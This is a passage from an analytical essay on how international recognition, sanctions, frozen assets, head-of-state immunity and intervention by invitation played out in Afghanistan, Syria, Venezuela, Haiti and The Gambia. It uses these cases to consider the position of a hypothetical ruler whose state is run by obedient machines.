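Non-recognition explains only some of Afghanistan's losses, because the country also faces sanctions and has lost most of its foreign aid. One way to separate these causes is to ask what would change if other governments recognised the Taliban and did nothing else.

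With recognition, the Taliban could have Afghanistan's UN seat and probably access to the International Monetary Fund. In 2021 the IMF withheld money because Afghanistan lacked a recognised government, including roughly $450 million in special drawing rights, reserve assets that members can exchange for hard currency. If the United States recognised the Taliban, they could name the person who gives instructions about the account holding Afghanistan's reserves in New York, but the money would stay blocked until Washington also lifted its order.

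UN sanctions would remain in force after recognition. The Security Council first imposed them in 1999, when the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden, and they apply to listed people and groups. Taliban ministers on the list have their assets frozen and need permission from a Council committee to travel abroad. Muttaqi needed an exemption to visit India in October 2025. Russia must apply these rules too, although it recognises the Taliban government. American sanctions also predate the present regime, since Washington designated the Taliban as terrorists in July 2002.

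Sanctions are also the main reason Afghans have trouble moving money. To pay a foreign supplier, an importer in Kabul needs an Afghan bank that has an account with a bank abroad, called a correspondent bank. In February 2022 the US Treasury licensed most ordinary transactions with Afghanistan, including those involving ministries under Taliban control. Many foreign banks still stayed away, because the business was small and a mistake could bring a large fine. The UN had to pay for its own work by flying in dollar notes, at least $2.9 billion by early 2024. Recognition might reassure a few banks, but it would not remove the legal risk.

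Lost aid probably did the most immediate damage. Before the takeover, foreign donors paid for about three-quarters of Afghan public spending, and they stopped most of this within weeks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Donors Back $280 Mln Transfer for Afghan Food, Health* reports that in December 2021, when many state employees had gone unpaid for months, donors agreed to move $280 million from a frozen $1.5 billion World Bank fund to food and health programmes. The World Bank has since paid for projects through UN agencies and charities, which lets it work in Afghanistan without giving money to the Taliban. Individual donors do the same. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has set aside 200 million kroner in its *Afghanistan Programme, 2026-2027* without recognising the Taliban.

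Aid of this kind has also been shrinking, for reasons largely unrelated to recognition. The United States ended nearly all its aid to Afghanistan in early 2025, although the Taliban's legal status in Washington had not changed. A UN-administered trust fund for Afghanistan received only $24.7 million that year, out of $265.5 million since it began, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). A separate humanitarian fund, which Amu TV described as one of the largest of its kind, took in $54.3 million and gave out $73.4 million, covering the difference with money it had received earlier. About half of Afghanistan's 45 million people need humanitarian help, according to Zelin, and some four million have returned from Pakistan and Iran since early 2025.

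Trade, by contrast, grew without recognition. Afghan exports roughly doubled in 2022 to almost $2 billion, helped by coal sales to Pakistan. Trade later suffered when Pakistan closed the border during its conflict with the Taliban, but recognition would not have kept the crossings open.

By 2024 the Afghan economy had shrunk by 27 per cent since the takeover, according to an article in Responsible Statecraft, which blamed both American sanctions and the Taliban's restrictions on women. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but the country had depended on aid meant to support a government the Taliban were fighting, and donors would have had good reason to cut it even if they had recognised the Taliban. A solo ruler who took over a richer country, with its own tax base and few foreign donors, would avoid much of this shock. Frozen reserves and banks' reluctance to do business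 with the country would still be a problem, particularly if the machines that kept order needed imported parts.

### Syria after Assad

Foreign governments were much quicker to accept Syria's new rulers than the Taliban. In December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), another Islamist armed movement, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the offensive that drove President Bashar al-Assad from Damascus. Its leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became president the next month. By Zelin's count, his government had at least 4,000 diplomatic engagements in about twenty months, more than the Taliban had in five years. Western states, Japan and South Korea accounted for 32 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of the Taliban's over the same period.

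Sharaa also gained things the Taliban still want. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced he would lift American sanctions on Syria, and he met Sharaa in Riyadh the next day. The European Union lifted its economic sanctions that month. Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid Syria's debt of roughly $15 million to the World Bank, which made the country eligible for new grants. Sharaa addressed the UN General Assembly in September, and in November the Security Council removed him from its sanctions list.

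Better control of the country cannot explain this. When Trump made his announcement, a Kurdish-led force held most of north-eastern Syria and Israeli troops occupied land in the south. That March, fighters aligned with the new government had taken part in massacres on the coast in which about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. After five months in power, the Taliban had a much firmer hold on Afghanistan than Sharaa had on Syria.

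Zelin attributes the difference mainly to conduct. Sharaa's movement rejected global jihad, promised that nobody would use Syria to attack its neighbours, and began reforming state institutions. It had started to change years before it reached Damascus, while it governed the north-western province of Idlib. Zelin says that Washington has asked less of the Taliban and received nothing, and rejects the charge that it simply favoured one former enemy over another.

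The order of events in 2025 makes this explanation incomplete. When Trump met Sharaa, he gave him a list of requests that included removing foreign militants and establishing relations with Israel. Trump promised to lift the sanctions before Syria had fulfilled them. Foreign governments also had much to gain from Sharaa's success. Assad's fall had broken Iran's land route to its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, which pleased the Gulf states, Israel and Washington. Turkey and several European countries hoped that Syrian refugees would go home, and the United States wanted a partner against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had once ruled much of Syria. The Taliban could offer some help with migration and against Islamic State's Afghan branch, but they had come to power by defeating a government that the West had supported for twenty years.

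Sharaa also faced no serious rival for Syria's representation abroad. Assad fled to Moscow and did not form a government in exile, and his ambassador at the UN soon began taking instructions from the new authorities. The Afghan republic's diplomats in New York did not take instructions from the Taliban.

Foreign governments have often asked the Taliban to form an inclusive government, a Kabul university lecturer told Tolo News in an interview reported by IANS. A solo ruler could not form one without ceasing to rule alone. Sharaa's experience suggests that the demand may be negotiable, since he kept most of the power and still won acceptance. But he had ended Iran's use of Syria and could help fight Islamic State. A solo ruler would have to offer something that other governments wanted as much.

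## Venezuela: assets abroad and the ruler's own immunity

For four years, two men claimed Venezuela's presidency. Nicolás Maduro controlled the army and the territory and kept the country's seat at the United Nations. Juan Guaidó had no soldiers, but Britain and the United States let him decide who acted there for Venezuela's central bank and state oil company. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and he is now arguing in a New York court that a head of state cannot stand trial there.

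The dispute began with Maduro's re-election in May 2018, which much of the opposition boycotted and many governments rejected. On 23 January 2019 Guaidó, who led the opposition-controlled National Assembly, declared himself interim president, arguing that the presidency was vacant. The United States recognised him the same day, and more than 50 other governments eventually followed. China, Russia and Cuba continued to deal with Maduro. When Guaidó called on the army to change sides that April, very few soldiers did.

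### The gold in London

The Bank of England stores gold for other central banks, including about 31 tonnes for Venezuela's. It releases gold only when its customer tells it to, and from 2019 two boards, one appointed by Maduro and the other by Guaidó, claimed to speak for Venezuela's central bank. If the Bank of England obeyed the wrong board, it might later have to pay the right one as well. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued for the gold, then worth almost $2 billion, and said the money would go to the United Nations Development Programme for pandemic relief.

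In February 2019 the foreign secretary said that Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president, and British judges had to accept that statement. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might still accept Maduro as president in fact, because it had kept an ambassador in Caracas. The UK Supreme Court rejected that reading in December 2021. It reasoned that a country has only one president at a time, so by naming Guaidó the government had ruled out Maduro for every purpose. The judges therefore had no reason to ask who controlled Venezuela.

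British courts still had to decide whether Guaidó's appointments to the central bank were valid. They do not normally question a recognised foreign government's official acts in its own country, but Venezuela's highest court, which was loyal to Maduro, had annulled the appointments. The UK Supreme Court sent the issue back to the High Court, where a judge refused in July 2022 to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings, and Guaidó's board won.

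Guaidó's court victory came too late to help him much. At the end of 2022 opposition legislators voted to abolish his interim government, and Britain stopped recognising him but did not recognise Maduro. The gold stayed in the vault, and by October 2026 it was worth about $4 billion, roughly twice its value in the 2022 judgment, according to *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026).

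Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president after Maduro's capture, demanded the gold back that month, telling the Bank of England "enough with the excuses" (AFP, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). Her government raised it again in December with Chris Elmore, the first British minister to visit Venezuela in 16 years (MercoPress, *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England*, 2026). Britain replied that it could not intervene and referred both Venezuelan camps to the courts (Martinez, *UK Leaves Venezuela Gold Fight to Courts*, 2026). The British government has more influence than this reply suggests, because if ministers clearly recognised Rodríguez as head of state, judges would have to accept that, just as they accepted the statement about Guaidó.

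### American accounts and Citgo

The United States gave Guaidó control of Venezuela's bank accounts without a lawsuit, using the certification law it later applied to Afghanistan's reserves. That law also covers foreign governments' accounts at insured American banks. A bank that follows the certified person's instructions has met its legal obligation and cannot be made to pay again. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified Guaidó on 25 January 2019, two days after the United States recognised him.

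In April 2020 about $342 million moved from the Venezuelan central bank's account at Citibank to one at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Guaidó's team needed licences from the US Treasury to spend any of it. Later that year the team used some of the money to offer about 62,000 Venezuelan health workers $100 a month through an online payment service. Maduro's government blocked the service's website, which made it hard to get the money to the workers.

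Citgo, an American refining company, belongs to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, through a chain of holding companies. Guaidó's side appointed a new PDVSA board in February 2019, and that board replaced the directors further down the chain. The old directors sued in Delaware. They lost that August, even though Maduro controlled PDVSA's headquarters, oilfields and staff in Venezuela. The court deferred to the American president, who alone decides whom the United States recognises, and would not question a recognised government's appointments.

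But the new directors could not protect Citgo from Venezuela's creditors. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had won an arbitration award of about $1.2 billion after Venezuela took over its gold project. PDVSA was legally separate from the state and did not owe this debt, but in 2018 a federal judge in Delaware found that the government controlled PDVSA so extensively that Crystallex could collect from the company's American shares. The state's tight control of PDVSA therefore made the company's foreign property easier to seize, as in the dissenting judge's argument about Afghanistan's central bank.

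Other creditors joined the case, and in November 2025 the Delaware court approved the sale of Citgo's parent company for $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. Venezuela appealed. In October 2026 the appeals judges seemed sceptical of the argument that an appearance of bias had tainted the sale, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. Gold Reserve, another mining company, has since asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a $12.13 billion bid (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*).

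Maduro's removal also reopened the question of who represents Venezuela in the case. In June 2026 Crystallex cited Rodríguez's new administration in asking the appeals court to make Venezuela's lawyers prove their authority, according to Law360's *Crystallex Warns Of Delay Tactic In Citgo Sale Appeal*.

### The IMF's poll

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) follows the views of its member governments when deciding whom to deal with, and their votes depend largely on the size of their economies. In March 2020 it turned down Maduro's request for $5 billion in emergency lending because its members did not agree on who governed Venezuela. In August 2021 it gave all its members new special drawing rights, the reserve assets it also withheld from the Taliban. Venezuela's share was worth about $5 billion, but neither Maduro nor Guaidó could use it.

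A poll of IMF members in April 2026 restored Venezuela's access to $4.9 billion in frozen reserves (Lopez, 2026, *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule*). After earthquakes that summer, the IMF's managing director discussed the money directly with Rodríguez, whom Lawder (2026) called the acting president in *IMF's Georgieva, Venezuelan acting president discuss use of SDRs for earthquake needs*. In July Venezuela drew $346 million for reconstruction, its first withdrawal since dealings with the IMF resumed (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes*). By early October the IMF was considering opening an office in the country, but Rodríguez had not asked for a loan (Confirmado, 2026, *El FMI analiza abrir una oficina en Venezuela*).

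The IMF changed its position after other governments changed their view of who should have the money. Better control of the country cannot explain the change. Maduro's hold on Venezuela in 2021 was at least as firm as Rodríguez's in the months after a foreign raid on the capital, and many of the same officials worked for both.

### Selling oil and borrowing in the country's name

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge explained why acceptance as a government is worth so much money. He compared a gang that captures a warehouse with one that captures a country. The warehouse's owner can recover stolen goods from whoever bought them. But anyone who buys oil from the gang running a country becomes the oil's legal owner, and foreign courts and police will protect the purchase. Pogge called this power to sell a country's resources the international resource privilege.

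Pogge called the power to borrow in a country's name the international borrowing privilege. The debt binds later governments, even if the borrower was a dictator who spent the money on his own security. Pogge argued that these privileges help repressive rulers stay in office and encourage coups, because whoever seizes the government gets the income and credit.

A ruler can lose the resource privilege in one country and keep it in another, as Maduro did. In 2018 American refineries paid PDVSA for roughly 500,000 barrels of Venezuelan crude a day. In January 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that let them keep buying briefly, but only if they paid into accounts Maduro could not reach, and the trade soon stopped. Maduro went on selling to China, often at a discount and through intermediaries. China's government still accepted him as president, so a Chinese buyer had little reason to fear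 that a local court would hand the cargo to Guaidó. A solo ruler with oil to sell might therefore need only a few large buyers.

The borrowing privilege can be expensive for the country. In May 2017 the asset-management arm of Goldman Sachs paid about $865 million for PDVSA bonds held by Venezuela's central bank, with a face value of $2.8 billion. Maduro's government got dollars it badly needed, and PDVSA owed a foreign investor the full $2.8 billion. Julio Borges, who then led the National Assembly, said he would advise a future democratic government not to pay. That August the United States barred American investors from most new Venezuelan debt. The sanctions cut Maduro off from his best source of credit about 17 months before Washington recognised anyone else as president.

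PDVSA's bonds due in 2020 have tested whether a successor can refuse to pay. In October 2016 PDVSA persuaded holders of older bonds to exchange them for about $3.4 billion of these, with 50.1 per cent of Citgo's holding company as collateral. The National Assembly had already objected to the pledge. After 2019 Guaidó's side asked a New York court to declare the bonds invalid because Venezuela's constitution requires the Assembly to approve contracts of national public interest. American judges concluded that these bonds did not need that approval. *Tribunal de EEUU confirma validez de los Bonos PDVSA 2020* (Padilla 2026) reports that an appeals court confirmed in October 2026 that the bonds are valid. The oil concession that Tinoco granted in Costa Rica had failed for lack of a legislative vote. A missing vote can therefore defeat a ruler's contract, but only if the country's law clearly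 requires one.

But the bondholders have not been able to collect, because the US Treasury has repeatedly stopped them from seizing the Citgo shares, most recently until 18 December 2026 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*).

The main objection to Pogge is that he blames international rules for harm that domestic institutions cause. The philosopher Mathias Risse argues that the quality of a country's own institutions largely explains whether it becomes rich or poor. Norway sells oil and Botswana sells diamonds under the same international rules as everyone else, and both have done well. Pogge replied that differences between countries do not show that the rules are harmless, just as differences between pupils in one class do not show that the teacher is. The rules may do most damage where institutions are already weak.

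Venezuela's decline gives Risse's side considerable support. Oil production had roughly halved and hyperinflation had begun before the oil sanctions of 2019, after years of price controls, heavy money-printing and neglect of PDVSA. But those policies lasted longer because the government could sell oil and issue bonds. The years after 2019 show a practical problem with withdrawing those privileges. Maduro lost much of his income but remained in power, while ordinary Venezuelans had to live with a poorer state.

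Pogge's worry about coups would apply more strongly to an AI-run state. A dictator usually has to share oil money with generals and party bosses to keep them loyal. A solo ruler whose machines obey orders could keep far more of it, or spend it on more machines. Even if machines guarded the wells, the oil's value would still depend on foreign buyers and their courts.

### Immunity and the Noriega precedent

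Head-of-state immunity protects a serving head of state from arrest and trial in foreign courts, for private acts as well as official ones. Heads of government and foreign ministers have it too. Lawyers call this personal immunity because it protects whoever holds the office, and it ends when that person leaves. A former leader keeps only conduct-based immunity, which covers official acts.

The International Court of Justice applied these rules in 2002, when it ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister. The immunity exists so that other countries cannot stop leaders from doing their jobs. The Court said that a leader's own country can still try him or waive his immunity, a foreign court can try him for some acts once he has left office, and an international court can try him if it has jurisdiction.

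The American precedent is Manuel Noriega, who ran Panama in the 1980s as its military commander while others held the presidency. When President Eric Arturo Delvalle tried to dismiss him, Noriega refused to go and the legislature removed Delvalle instead. According to the National Constitution Center, the United States continued to treat Delvalle as Panama's leader and, after a disputed election, recognised Guillermo Endara. In December 1989 Noriega took the title of head of state. American troops invaded five days later, and he was brought before a Florida court on drug charges.

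In June 1990 Judge William Hoeveler rejected Noriega's claim of immunity because the American president decides whom to recognise, and the United States had never recognised Noriega as head of state. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1997, noting that Panama had not asked for immunity on his behalf. Dick Gregorie, the retired prosecutor who had indicted Noriega, told Fortune (2026) that Maduro would lose for the same reason.

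Maduro has a better claim to immunity than Noriega did. He had been president since 2013 and had been sworn in for a third term in January 2025, whereas Panama had another president for most of Noriega's rule. Maduro's lawyer, Barry Pollack, told the court that no American judge had ever tried a foreign leader whose own country recognised him as head of state when he was charged, according to ABC News' *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims* (2026).

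### The capture and the court's power to try him

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York. Lawyers who disagree about his immunity agree that the raid was illegal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Which Immunity for Nicolás Maduro?* argues that he is immune and calls the raid a plain breach of the UN Charter's ban on force. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* argues that he is not immune, but says there is "no doubt" that the raid violated international law.

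An American court can try a defendant even if the government brought him before it illegally. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1886 for a man whom an American agent had abducted from Peru, and in 1992 for a man kidnapped from Mexico at the US government's behest. The Court reasoned that a defendant who knows the charges and receives a fair trial has had what the Constitution guarantees. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, international law has a similar principle. Israel broke the law by kidnapping the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, but not by trying him. Judges in some countries dismiss such cases, though apparently not because they think international law requires it.

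Venezuela could therefore have a good claim against the United States over the raid even if the raid gives Maduro no defence. But if he has personal immunity, the court cannot try him, even if his arrest was lawful. Neither his guards nor his country's borders prevented his capture, and his defence now depends mainly on whether an American judge will treat him as a head of state.

### Whether non-recognition removes immunity

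The prosecutors mainly argue that the United States has not recognised Maduro as president since January 2019 and that a judge cannot overrule that decision. American courts defer to the US president on recognition. According to Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial*, if the US president recognised someone as a serving head of state, international law would require a court to dismiss a prosecution of that person.

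EJIL: Talk! objects that customary international law contains no exception for leaders whom the prosecuting state does not recognise. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission said that immunity belongs to those who "actually hold" the office, however they gained it. France's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2025, in a case about Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad. It reasoned that if immunity depended on recognition, any government could expose a foreign leader to prosecution by ceasing to recognise him. EJIL: Talk! adds that even under American law, judges must accept the president's decision on recognition but may decide its legal consequences for themselves.

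Transnational Litigation Blog takes the French court's concern seriously but thinks it does not apply to Maduro. Administrations of both American parties refused to recognise him, as did more than 50 other countries, and Venezuela's own National Assembly declared in 2019 that he was not president. He might once have based a claim to immunity on his exercise of the office's powers, but he no longer exercises them. The blog also opposes letting prosecutors decide the whole question of immunity, because the branch of government that brings the case would then decide whether the defendant has a defence.

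The argument that Maduro no longer holds office is the weakest of these. If it were enough by itself, a foreign state could end a president's immunity by kidnapping him, which is the kind of interference the immunity exists to prevent. The number of countries that rejected him is more persuasive, but it makes his immunity depend on a count of governments, and nobody has settled how many are enough.

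If the court denies Maduro personal immunity, he will still argue that the charges concern official acts. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, drug trafficking is not an official act, even when someone uses diplomatic passports and police escorts to do it. That argument may be less convincing for conspiracy to commit torture, a charge added in October 2026. Prosecutors say Maduro advised on methods and received reports about prisoners, which sounds much more like a head of government's work. Some lawyers think former leaders have no immunity for torture, but according to EJIL: Talk!, the United States has itself argued against such exceptions.

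The court has not yet ruled on immunity. Judge Alvin Hellerstein died on 28 October at 92, and Judge Analisa Torres took over. Prosecutors filed an expanded reply to the immunity motions on 30 November. The court will hear arguments on 17 December, and a trial would begin on 14 June 2027, according to *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro* (Torres, 2026). *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro's Immunity Arguments* (Dodge, 2026) says Maduro's motion faces an "uphill battle", and the Noriega ruling makes that a reasonable forecast. A French judge might well decide the same question differently, so a solo ruler recognised by only some countries would have to consider the risk of being denied immunity before every foreign trip.

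### Who governed after Maduro

Foreign governments mostly dealt with Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, rather than with the opposition they had supported. She took office within days of the raid under the constitution's rules for an absent president. The United States and several other countries had said that the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, won the July 2024 presidential election. But Rodríguez controlled the ministries and the armed forces, and Washington chose to work with her. Guaidó's experience had shown that a recognised president could do little without that control.

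Rodríguez's government sells oil on terms that Washington sets. *General License No. 52C*, which the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) issued in September 2026, lets established American companies do business with the state oil company, PDVSA. They must pay what they owe PDVSA, apart from local taxes and fees, into special deposit funds or another account that the Treasury names. Their contracts must require disputes to be resolved in the United States, Britain, France or Singapore. Rodríguez has regained much of the resource privilege that Maduro lost in the American market, but she does not freely control the proceeds.

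The raid removed Maduro without destroying the government, because thousands of officials and soldiers could take orders from someone else. If an AI-run state's machines obeyed only the ruler, a foreign power could disable its government with one arrest. The ruler's personal immunity would then matter to the regime's survival, but foreign judges would decide whether it applied, and the ruler could not use the machines to force their decision.

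A solo ruler could reduce this danger by giving a deputy authority over the machines, but the deputy's interests might change after the ruler is captured. In January Rodríguez called Maduro "the only President of Venezuela". EFE's *EE. UU. rechaza la inmunidad de Maduro* (2026) reports that by October American prosecutors had told the court that her government had claimed immunity for her but not for him. That silence deprives Maduro of support from the state whose immunity he is invoking, although it is not a formal waiver, which has to be explicit. An American appeals court counted similar silence against Noriega.

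## Haiti and The Gambia: when the recognised president is in exile

Recognition gave Juan Guaidó control of Venezuelan bank accounts, but it did not bring him an army. Foreign armies did intervene for two other recognised presidents who had no troops. American forces opened the way for Jean-Bertrand Aristide to return to Haiti in 1994, three years after a coup, and West African forces entered The Gambia in 2017 in support of Adama Barrow, who had never governed the country. In both cases, the men who held the capital left almost without a fight.

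### How an exile can invite an army

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Most lawyers think the ban does not apply when a state agrees to the presence of foreign troops, because nobody is using force against that state. Lawyers call this intervention by invitation. A state consents through its government, so the legality of an operation can depend on which of two rivals is the government. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that a government, but not its opponents, may ask for foreign intervention.

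If the government is whoever has effective control, a usurper can invite foreign troops and a president in exile cannot. But since the 1990s, other states have several times accepted a request for troops from an elected president who had lost control. Barber found that international bodies supported these presidents, as did the state that sent troops.

Her Sierra Leone case is weaker than it looks. President Kabbah fled to Guinea after the 1997 coup and asked for help, and by March 1998 Nigerian troops had restored him to power. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, treat this as an intervention at the request of a deposed democratic president. Corten, in *Intervention by Invitation*, points out that the Nigerian-led force claimed self-defence, since its soldiers were already in the country under an earlier agreement.

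International law may also limit the military help a government can invite from abroad. In 2011 the Institut de droit international, a learned society of lawyers, resolved that foreign military help is unlawful when its object is to support a government against its own population. Corten defends this rule, arguing that states never openly justify an intervention in those terms and instead cite terrorism or another country's interference. Other lawyers think a government's request is enough to make the help lawful. A recognised solo ruler could therefore probably find a lawful-sounding reason for an ally to send troops or drones. If other states recognised a rival in exile instead, the rival might be able to invite a foreign army to act against the ruler.

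### Haiti, 1991 to 1994

Aristide, a Catholic priest, won Haiti's presidency in December 1990 with about 67.5 per cent of the vote, in what many observers considered the country's first free election. Soldiers overthrew him on 30 September 1991, less than eight months into his term. General Raoul Cédras led the new regime, which appointed a figurehead president. Other governments still recognised Aristide, and his diplomats kept Haiti's UN seat.

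Within two days, the OAS demanded Aristide's return, and in early October it called for a trade embargo. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995), European countries could not agree to join the embargo and kept shipping goods, and sporadic oil deliveries kept the country supplied with fuel. An aid organisation reported near-famine in some areas, while many officers reportedly made money from contraband and drugs. The embargo was therefore hardest on people who had no say in whether Aristide returned.

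Tighter sanctions had more effect, at least briefly. In June 1993 the UN Security Council imposed a worldwide oil and arms embargo and froze the Haitian government's foreign assets. The United States froze the assets of the coup's leaders and supporters and barred them from entering the country. Cédras then went to New York for talks and on 3 July signed the Governors Island Agreement, under which he would retire and Aristide would return by 30 October. But the agreement suspended the sanctions as soon as Aristide's new prime minister took office, several steps before Cédras had to leave. After the suspension, opponents of the deal murdered Aristide's justice minister and a prominent supporter. The Security Council reimposed the sanctions in October, and Aristide stayed abroad.

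On 31 July 1994 the Security Council adopted Resolution 940, which authorised a multinational force to use "all necessary means" to remove the military leaders and restore Aristide's government. Twelve members voted for it, and Brazil and China abstained. The UN Security Council's *3413th Meeting* (1994) records Haiti's envoy, who represented Aristide, giving his government's consent. The operation did not depend on that consent, because its main legal basis was the Council's power under Chapter VII of the Charter to authorise force against threats to peace, but the consent made it harder to describe the operation as an attack on Haiti.

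Governments could recognise Aristide without supporting the use of force to restore him. Mexico, Cuba, Uruguay and Venezuela wanted him back, but each told the Council that it opposed military action. Mexico denied that Haiti threatened international peace and complained that the resolution set no time limit. Aristide was also cautious in public. Girard (2004), in *Peacekeeping, Politics, and the 1994 US Intervention in Haiti*, found that he called for American intervention three times in June 1994 and then denied it, while privately lobbying President Bill Clinton's advisers to intervene.

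Clinton had his own reasons to act. About 150,000 Haitians had fled their country, many of them towards Florida. Black members of Congress whose votes he needed were pressing him to intervene, and critics were calling him weak. American planners prepared to send more than 20,000 troops against a Haitian force of about 7,000, beginning with the largest American airborne assault since the Second World War.

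Paratroopers were already in the air on 18 September when a delegation led by former US president Jimmy Carter reached a deal with the regime. The regime's leaders promised to step down and let Aristide return by 15 October in return for an amnesty. American troops landed the next day without opposition, as part of a force that Girard puts at 23,000. Cédras also obtained American payments and services worth $1 million, by Girard's account, before he left for Panama in October, and Aristide returned on the 15th.

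Cédras held power for three years while other governments recognised Aristide, and agreed to leave within a day once an American invasion was under way. Recognition still affected how the crisis ended, because American troops could restore an existing president instead of choosing a new government or running Haiti themselves.

### The Gambia, January 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994. On 1 December 2016 he lost an election to Barrow and conceded defeat, but a week later he rejected the result and demanded a new vote. Parliament extended his term by three months. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that includes The Gambia, announced on 17 December that it would take "all necessary measures" to enforce the result. The African Union said it would stop recognising Jammeh on 19 January, when Barrow was due to take office.

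Barrow took the oath that day in the Gambian embassy in Dakar, the capital of neighbouring Senegal. He immediately appealed for help to ECOWAS, the African Union and, above all, the Security Council. The Council then voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 2337, which endorsed the African organisations' recognition of him as president. Senegal's draft had referred to "all necessary measures", the usual UN phrase for military force. The final text supported ECOWAS in using "political means first", according to iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow*. At the UN Security Council's *7866th meeting* (2017), Uruguay and Bolivia said the resolution did not authorise force.

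Senegalese troops crossed the border hours later and met no resistance. La Voce di New York (2017) had reported troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Mali gathering there. The whole force had about 7,000 soldiers, while The Gambia had at most a few thousand. The Gambian army chief had said his men would not fight over a political dispute. ECOWAS paused the advance for final talks, and on 21 January Jammeh flew into exile in Equatorial Guinea.

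Because the Council had not authorised the operation, its legality depended heavily on Barrow's invitation. Brunner considers the invitation the only possible legal basis, and a doubtful one. Corten notes that Barrow controlled no Gambian territory when he issued it and that, by some accounts, the operation had already begun. Mohamed Helal, in *Crisis in The Gambia* (Opinio Juris, 2017), calls the right of a president who has never governed to invite foreign troops "at best, questionable". A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog argues instead that Barrow was the properly inaugurated president and that his consent most likely made the operation lawful.

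Corten attributes the lack of protest to the Council having already recognised Barrow as president. The Council avoided setting a precedent for authorising force in an election dispute, but made Barrow's consent very hard to challenge. Russia had no such support in 2014 when it cited Viktor Yanukovych's request to intervene in Ukraine. Yanukovych had governed his country, unlike Barrow, so control of territory cannot explain why other states reacted differently.

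Jammeh held the capital, the courts and parliament, but to become the recognised president, Barrow needed only an embassy beyond Jammeh's reach and foreign governments that accepted the election result. A solo ruler who allowed a real election and lost could also find that foreign governments recognised the winner.

### Rules against coups

The OAS and the African Union both have standing rules about coups. In June 1991 the OAS agreed in Resolution 1080 that its members would meet within ten days of any sudden interruption of democratic government in the region. Haiti was the first test of the resolution, less than four months later. The OAS later gained the power to suspend a member whose elected government had been overthrown by force, and in 2001 it set out its commitments more fully in the Inter-American Democratic Charter.

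The OAS has applied these rules unevenly. It imposed no economic sanctions on Peru after Fujimori closed Congress in 1992. It reacted much more strongly in 2009, suspending Honduras after soldiers there put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. No country recognised the government that replaced him, but nobody sent troops, and Zelaya never returned to office. The new government stayed until the winner of an already scheduled election took over in January 2010.

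Since 2000, African Union rules have barred governments that take power unconstitutionally from taking part in the union's activities. These rules cover incumbents who refuse to leave office after losing an election, as Jammeh did. A charter adopted in 2007 also bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore constitutional order.

The African Union suspended Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon after coups there between 2020 and 2023. It did not suspend Chad in 2021, when soldiers installed the dead president's son and ignored the constitutional succession. It has been least consistent about what coup leaders may do afterwards. Egypt returned to full membership in 2014 after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed the elected president a year earlier, won the presidency himself. Gabon returned in 2025 after its coup leader was elected president. The suspension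 of a state ruled by one person might therefore last only until that ruler holds an election they control.

ECOWAS went further in 1999, when its members agreed that it could intervene if someone overthrew an elected government, and that its security council could authorise military action by a two-thirds vote. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that each member gave lasting consent by accepting these terms, so a new junta cannot cancel it just by objecting. They dispute the view of the legal scholar Erika de Wet, who thinks a state must consent again when the intervention is about to happen. If Buchan and Tsagourias are right, a solo ruler in West Africa could be bound by a predecessor's consent to intervention, even if its purpose was to remove that ruler.

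The coup in Niger tested that power in July 2023, when the head of the presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the junta a week to reinstate him or face possible military action. Mali and Burkina Faso, also under military rule, warned that they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war against them. While detained, Bazoum published an appeal in The Washington Post for help to "restore our constitutional order", but he did not explicitly ask for troops. ECOWAS announced a standby force on 10 August but never sent it.

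The legal case for helping Bazoum was at least as good as the case for helping Barrow. Bazoum had already governed, the Security Council had called his administration legitimate, and ECOWAS had a treaty provision for this situation. But Niger was harder to invade. It is a huge country with a larger army than The Gambia's, two allies had promised to fight alongside the junta, and the junta held its president prisoner. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024. By then Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had announced that they were leaving the bloc, and they left in January 2025. Any ruler could leave a treaty of this kind in the same way, although its terms would still apply during the notice period.

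ECOWAS members can still act quickly when the fighting looks manageable. In December 2025 Nigerian aircraft and troops helped Benin's government defeat a coup attempt within about a day. Benin's president was still in office and his government had asked for help, so nobody had to decide whether an exiled president could consent to intervention.

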